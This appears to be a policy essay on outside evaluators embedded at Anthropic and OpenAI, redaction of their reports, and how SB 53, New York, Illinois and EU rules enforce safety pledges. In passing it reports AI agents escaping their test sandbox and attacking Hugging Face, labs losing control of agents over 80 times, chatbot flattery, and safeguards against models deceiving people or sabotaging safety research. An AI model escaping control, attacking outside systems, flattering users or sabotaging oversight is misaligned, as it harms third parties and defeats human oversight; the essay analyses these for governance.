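METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument is reasonable on safety as well as commercial grounds, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would help every competing laboratory. But the company under review decides which evidence is too dangerous to publish, and it has an obvious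 interest in that decision.

Reviews can be published with less redaction than this. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no information important to its conclusions had been redacted except where the text noted it. The November assessment dealt with the speed of research, where the most informative facts are also the most valuable to competitors. An audit of a launch decision should be easier to publish, because a tester's objection and a manager's reply seldom reveal how to train a model.

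When a company cannot publish the evidence, it could let a second evaluator examine the same material and publish a separate conclusion. Readers would still have to take the evidence on trust, but they would learn whether the two evaluators agreed. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

Redaction also makes it harder for other researchers to improve the methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring loss of control. Accountants can keep a client's papers confidential partly because their profession already agrees on what good papers look like. AI evaluators are still working out what good evidence looks like, which will be difficult if each team's best evidence stays secret.

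### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its competitors did. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

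Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

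OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each organisation has its own project and terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, gives the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Question | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with four organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Set for each project; Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides |
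| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
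| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce can appeal to executives, then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic | Disclosures and cooling-off periods; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Power to block a release | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic's terms are better on most points than those for METR's two earlier reviews that autumn, since Anthropic gave up both its veto and its right to redact anything non-public. But it can still redact narrow categories of information, and if it interprets "model architecture" to cover whatever might help a competitor, the next assessment could have as many gaps as the last one.

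OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers were disappointed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the pilots do not meet the promise. The work with Goodfire is barely an audit, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

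OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would particularly hamper an audit of a qualitative launch criterion, because it would cover any model the company had held back. If OpenAI held back a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, Transluce could examine it but could not tell the public whether that decision had been reasonable.

The other restriction is that Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a tester says that she objected to a launch and that her manager told her to drop it. If the manager put nothing in writing and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The best evidence of a suppressed objection is often someone's account of it, though OpenAI can reasonably argue that the rule keeps mistaken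 gossip out of print. OpenAI's staff may also already be wary of talking after the company dismissed its technical contact for METR.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if an evaluator finds that managers ignored an objection to a model already on sale, a delay mostly protects the company.

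OpenAI's arrangement may be stronger in one respect, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's safety committee and can raise concerns with it directly. OpenAI's board can reverse a launch decision, so an evaluator can warn people who have the power to act, provided that they read the warning in time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what Apollo could not investigate.

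### Too close, too small and too dependent?

Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered "No." Gyges objects first to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

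Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges's argument also concerns METR's funding. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its assessments but accepts free credits for using their models, which are worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the RAND money would go to METR, but admits to having no proof.

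METR states on its home page that AI companies give it access and tokens, and it used the tokens from Anthropic in the autumn mostly to analyse data. Transluce similarly takes no payment from OpenAI but uses computing power that OpenAI pays for. An evaluator that had to buy all of its computing power might not be able to do the work, so free tokens are probably acceptable if the evaluator discloses their value and the company cannot cut them off during an assessment.

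However, disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence, and most of that evidence appeared after Gyges wrote. METR agreed five times that the risk was low, but this proves little either way, because an independent reviewer would also have agreed if the risk really was low. Its criticisms are more informative. In the same week that Anthropic told investors it might soon meet its threshold, METR announced that the company had plausibly met it in July. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please its friends would have put this more gently. Still, social ties could affect which questions a reviewer thinks of asking, and the published findings would not show this.

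Whether a review is too small depends on its task. Eleven weeks of two and a half people's time is about half a year's work for one person. That is very little for judging an entire company, but it would be ample for tracing 60 testers' flags through a single launch decision and interviewing the people who objected. A small team can audit a narrow criterion properly, as long as the company doesn't present the result as a verdict on everything it does. Both companies now plan to use several evaluators, which makes it less likely that the evaluators all share the same friends and blind spots.

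Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. The review would cost little compared with what depends on METR's reputation. The other evaluators could do the same.

Gyges considers METR's lack of authority the least of the objections, but it may be the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and the company could ask it to leave. Doing so would be embarrassing after Amodei's public commitment, and METR could disclose what had happened. That might normally be enough to protect METR's access, but it is weak protection if Anthropic has decided it cannot delay a launch.

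## Enforcing a qualitative pledge by law

Unlike METR, a state attorney general doesn't need a company's invitation and can ask a court to make the company hand over its records. The three American states with laws on the most advanced AI models require each company by law to write, publish and follow its own rules. The states could have gone further and set a safety standard for the models, as Congress did for drugs.

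### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Among other things, the framework must describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. Qualitative launch criteria can therefore have legal force in California, but each company decides what "adequate" means.

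The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. OpenAI's May 2025 pledge to block launches over "qualitative signals" about a model's personality almost certainly falls outside the act, because a flattering chatbot harms people in separate incidents.

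SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages it, and about whether a large company is following its framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework cannot defend itself by showing that it sincerely believed it was complying. However, a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

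SB 53 gives special protection to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. It must give them an anonymous channel and monthly updates on what it has done about their report. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the act does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees may safely report. If Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, these protections might not help him.

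Only the Attorney General can sue a company for violating its framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut this from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The act does not specify whether a company that releases a model in breach of its framework commits one violation or a new one every day.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

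The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. The group read the framework as requiring a model with High cyber capability to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

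OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the clause. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

The dispute was therefore about more than wording. Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model did not, based on proxy tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently.

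OpenAI had handled a similar doubt about cybersecurity differently. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it acknowledges that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards even under its own interpretation. This weakens its position but doesn't prove a breach, because the tests may have given much clearer results for autonomy than for cybersecurity.

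Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote in an X post quoted by Nolan that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar principle would make sense here. Without it, a company can publish a strict-sounding rule and then claim a weaker meaning once the rule becomes inconvenient. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no outcome appears to be public.

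The Preparedness Framework has since lost some of its legal importance. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The new document doesn't contain the disputed clause. Its top cybersecurity tier closely matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, but omits the promise to "halt further development". No public evidence shows that the complaint prompted the change, and OpenAI said it would keep using the older framework.

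A prosecutor could argue that both documents still bind the company, since OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices. The ban on misleading statements also covers what OpenAI says about the Preparedness Framework. But if a court accepted that only the newer document is the legal framework, OpenAI could break the older one without violating SB 53, as long as it was honest about doing so.

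### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. That office could perhaps settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex in advance by requiring companies to define the conditions on which their safeguards depend.

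Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit of whether a developer is complying with the law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, but the final act does not. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and the duty to have a framework starts at the same time.

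| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | New state office and Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

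The New York figure comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm's earlier summary gave $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union asks for something closer to a launch criterion. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that signs must define in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, it normally sets tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the current model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

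The company still chooses how much risk is acceptable. "Measurable" can also be interpreted loosely. OpenAI, for example, places a model in its middle tier for cyberattacks if it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and defines no tiers. However, the European Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. None of the three American acts gives a regulator such a direct way to stop a model.

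### Promises to customers and investors

Older laws against deception cover a wider range of safety promises than SB 53 does. California relied on them when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The July break-in at Hugging Face was not a reportable incident under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

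The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while breaking its internal policies and continuing despite warning signs. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. If that is true, even a prosecutor with a subpoena can struggle to get the records that an audit needs. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

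Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Courts have not yet decided either case.

A company accused of deception can often argue that its statement was puffery, meaning praise or reassurance too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. "We take safety seriously" would probably qualify. A pledge such as "We release no model until somebody outside the product team has answered every serious objection in writing" is harder to defend this way, because releasing a model with even one serious objection unanswered would prove it false.

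The best-known legal test of vague assurances to investors involved the bank Goldman Sachs. For years Goldman had told shareholders that it had "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest, and that its clients' interests always came first. In April 2010 the SEC accused it of selling clients a mortgage investment without telling them that a hedge fund that had helped design the investment was betting against it. Goldman's shares fell by about 13% that day, and it later paid $550 million to settle with the SEC. Shareholders sued, arguing that Goldman's assurances had kept the share price artificially high.

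In 2012 a trial judge refused to dismiss Goldman's assurances as mere puffery. The shareholders had a harder time showing that the assurances had affected the share price. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges deciding whether a statement affected the price should consider how generic it is, since a vague statement will usually move the price less than a specific one. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class, because Goldman's assurances were too general compared with the specific misconduct that had sent the shares down. The ruling matters because few investors lose enough to make suing alone worthwhile.

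An AI company that promised "robust safeguards" could make the same defence after a disaster. If it had promised never to release a model flagged by four or more testers, and then released one flagged by six, it would have done almost exactly what it promised not to do. Shareholders would still have to prove that the company knew its promise was false or was reckless about whether it was true, but the company's own log of flags would help them.

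Documents for a share offering are subject to stricter rules. Buyers can generally sue the company over an important false statement or a missing required fact without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, so the company has good reason to describe its risks in detail. Anthropic did some of this in its November 2026 filing, where it warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI speeding up its own research.

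Even that warning carries some legal risk. A company can mislead investors by describing something as a future possibility when it has already happened. Google's parent, Alphabet, had warned that security problems might harm it but had not disclosed one it already knew about. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July, so a shareholder could try a similar argument. Such a case would be hard to win because the threshold is too loosely defined for anyone to prove when Anthropic crossed it.

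### What a $1 million fine can deter

Suppose that Anthropic could launch a model two weeks early by breaking its framework. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $2.6 billion every two weeks. If the delay would cost 1% of that, breaking the rule is worth $26 million. A company that cared only about money would follow the rule if

chance of a penalty × total loss if penalised > $26 million.

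A single $1 million fine is far too small even if the company is certain to pay it. The loss needed to deter grows quickly as enforcement becomes less likely:

| Chance of a penalty | Loss needed to deter | Share of a year's revenue at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $26 million | 0.04% |
| 50% | $52 million | 0.08% |
| 10% | $260 million | 0.4% |
| 2% | $1.3 billion | 1.9% |

The 1% is an assumption. Some customers would buy two weeks later, and not all of the lost revenue would have been profit. If the delay cost the company only $5 million, the fine would still be too small. Losing its lead over a competitor could also cost the company much more than two weeks of sales.

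Europe's maximum fine would be about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue at that pace. That is enough to deter if the chance of paying it is above 1.3%, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. Consumer law can also produce large penalties, because a court may count violations separately for each customer. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so it would take about 10,400 violations to reach $26 million. At Florida's rate of $10,000, it would take 2,600.

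The risk to its reputation might deter the company more than any of the American fines. Large businesses and governments might well switch to other suppliers after a public finding that it broke the law. If such a finding cost the company 1% of a year's sales, or about $680 million, a 4% chance of one would be enough to deter it. But reputation is a poor safeguard against a fault that customers enjoy, as many enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery.

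A regulator that licensed the sale of advanced models could also punish a company by suspending sales of its new version. If holding back that version costs the company $26 million per fortnight, a two-week suspension would cancel the gain from launching two weeks early. With a 10% chance of enforcement, the suspension would have to last 20 weeks to cancel the expected gain. Regulators might hesitate to take a popular model away from its users for that long, and the company would know this.

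California and Delaware had similar leverage over OpenAI in 2025, when the company needed their attorneys general to let it restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. The most relevant one requires directors of the new corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. The leverage was unusually good because OpenAI had to agree to the concessions before it could restructure, but it depended on OpenAI needing a kind of approval that few companies need more than once.

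Insurance could take effect before a launch instead of after a violation. If an insurer covers $1 billion of harm from a model, and skipping a safety check raises the chance of a payout by three percentage points, a fair premium would rise by $30 million, more than the company gains by launching early. The insurer would need to see the company's decision records to know that the company had skipped the check. The insurer might also refuse to cover the worst catastrophes.

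A small fine can still be useful. Many people obey laws without calculating their odds of being punished, and a safety officer who can say "this would be illegal" is more likely to win an argument with a product manager. A court's finding of a violation could also help customers and shareholders in later lawsuits. But a $1 million fine will do little to deter a company under heavy pressure to launch, which is the kind that most needs deterring.

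### Do these laws reward vague pledges?

A much larger fine would give a company more reason to keep its pledge, but also more reason to word it vaguely. Suppose the company has a 5% chance each year of a provable breach if the pledge is precise, and a 0.5% chance if it is vague. Vague wording would save the company an average of $45,000 a year if the fine were $1 million, which hardly matters, but $45 million a year if the fine were $1 billion.

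Securities law encourages companies to be specific about dangers but vague about how they will respond. Saying nothing can be even safer, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that pure silence does not support a claim under the main rule against securities fraud. Share offerings are an exception, because the law requires companies to disclose certain facts when they sell shares.

Some evidence suggests that companies are retreating from firm promises. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 made frameworks binding. The timing suggests the law may have played a part, but Anthropic gave several other reasons, and a $1 million fine seems too small to explain the change.

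Legislators can counter the incentive by requiring a minimum level of detail. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but not what it must say about them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026) treats the level of detail as a choice California still has to make in applying the act. The state could require every framework to name the person who decides, the evidence that person must consider, the deadline for answering an objection and the method for recording an override. A company could still call its safeguards "adequate", but it would have to show who judged them so and why. Courts could also impose smaller penalties on a company that wrote a precise rule, broke it once and promptly reported the breach.

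### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe the main steps: each company would adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested about ten people would watch over it.

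The accord could still be useful, because an auditor who reports to a board committee might tell directors about an objection that managers had suppressed, and Illinois is the only state that will require a regular audit. But the accord sets no penalty and does not define "robust". It may gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that publicly claims to follow it but does not could face legal action for deceiving customers. The text also leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

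Congress has several stronger options. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. A company that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. At the minimum rate, two weeks of fines would total $14 million, less than the $26 million in the example, but the fines would continue for as long as the company refused to take part. The bill would force companies to hand over evidence but would not set a standard for their models to meet. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people across the country who report AI dangers. Neither bill appears to have passed by early December 2026, and both will lapse if they do not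 pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Congress could also weaken the existing rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If a national law replaced the state acts with something like the accord, companies would have fewer enforceable duties than they do now.

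### The case against legal duties based on judgment

A law that punishes "inadequate" safeguards gives officials a lot of room to decide whom to punish, and companies cannot easily obey it if they learn what it means only when a prosecutor sues them. When Hochul signed the first version of New York's act, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

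OpenAI made a related complaint about California's lawsuit, telling Boone that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. The company has a point, since The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the July incident. But prosecutors cannot sue everyone at once, and it is not arbitrary to start with a company whose agents spent days attacking another business.

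Favouritism is a more serious danger. An official who can call the same safeguards adequate or inadequate could be lenient with a friendly company and delay a critic's models for months. The accord does little to prevent this, because Trump said he would choose its overseer after consulting the industry. A hard threshold would leave an official less to decide, although officials can also choose thresholds that suit their friends.

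Vague duties may favour large companies even when officials are honest. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the added costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, though he thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53's revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from its heaviest duties, which reduces the problem for now.

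These objections are much stronger against a legal duty to make the right decision than against a duty to follow a proper process in making it. A judge can determine whether a company answered a tester's objection before the launch without knowing how safe the model was. Courts could penalize the decision itself only in extreme cases, such as a release that nine out of ten independent experts would have refused. Under such a rule, a careful company would sometimes release a bad model and pay no fine, though people harmed by the model could still sue.

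Prosecutors should also have to explain their decisions on complaints. Ten months after the Midas Project's complaint, the public does not know whether California found no breach, found one but took no action, or never investigated. If the Attorney General had to publish a reasoned answer to such complaints within, say, six months, other companies would learn how the state interprets an ambiguous framework, and favouritism would be easier to spot.
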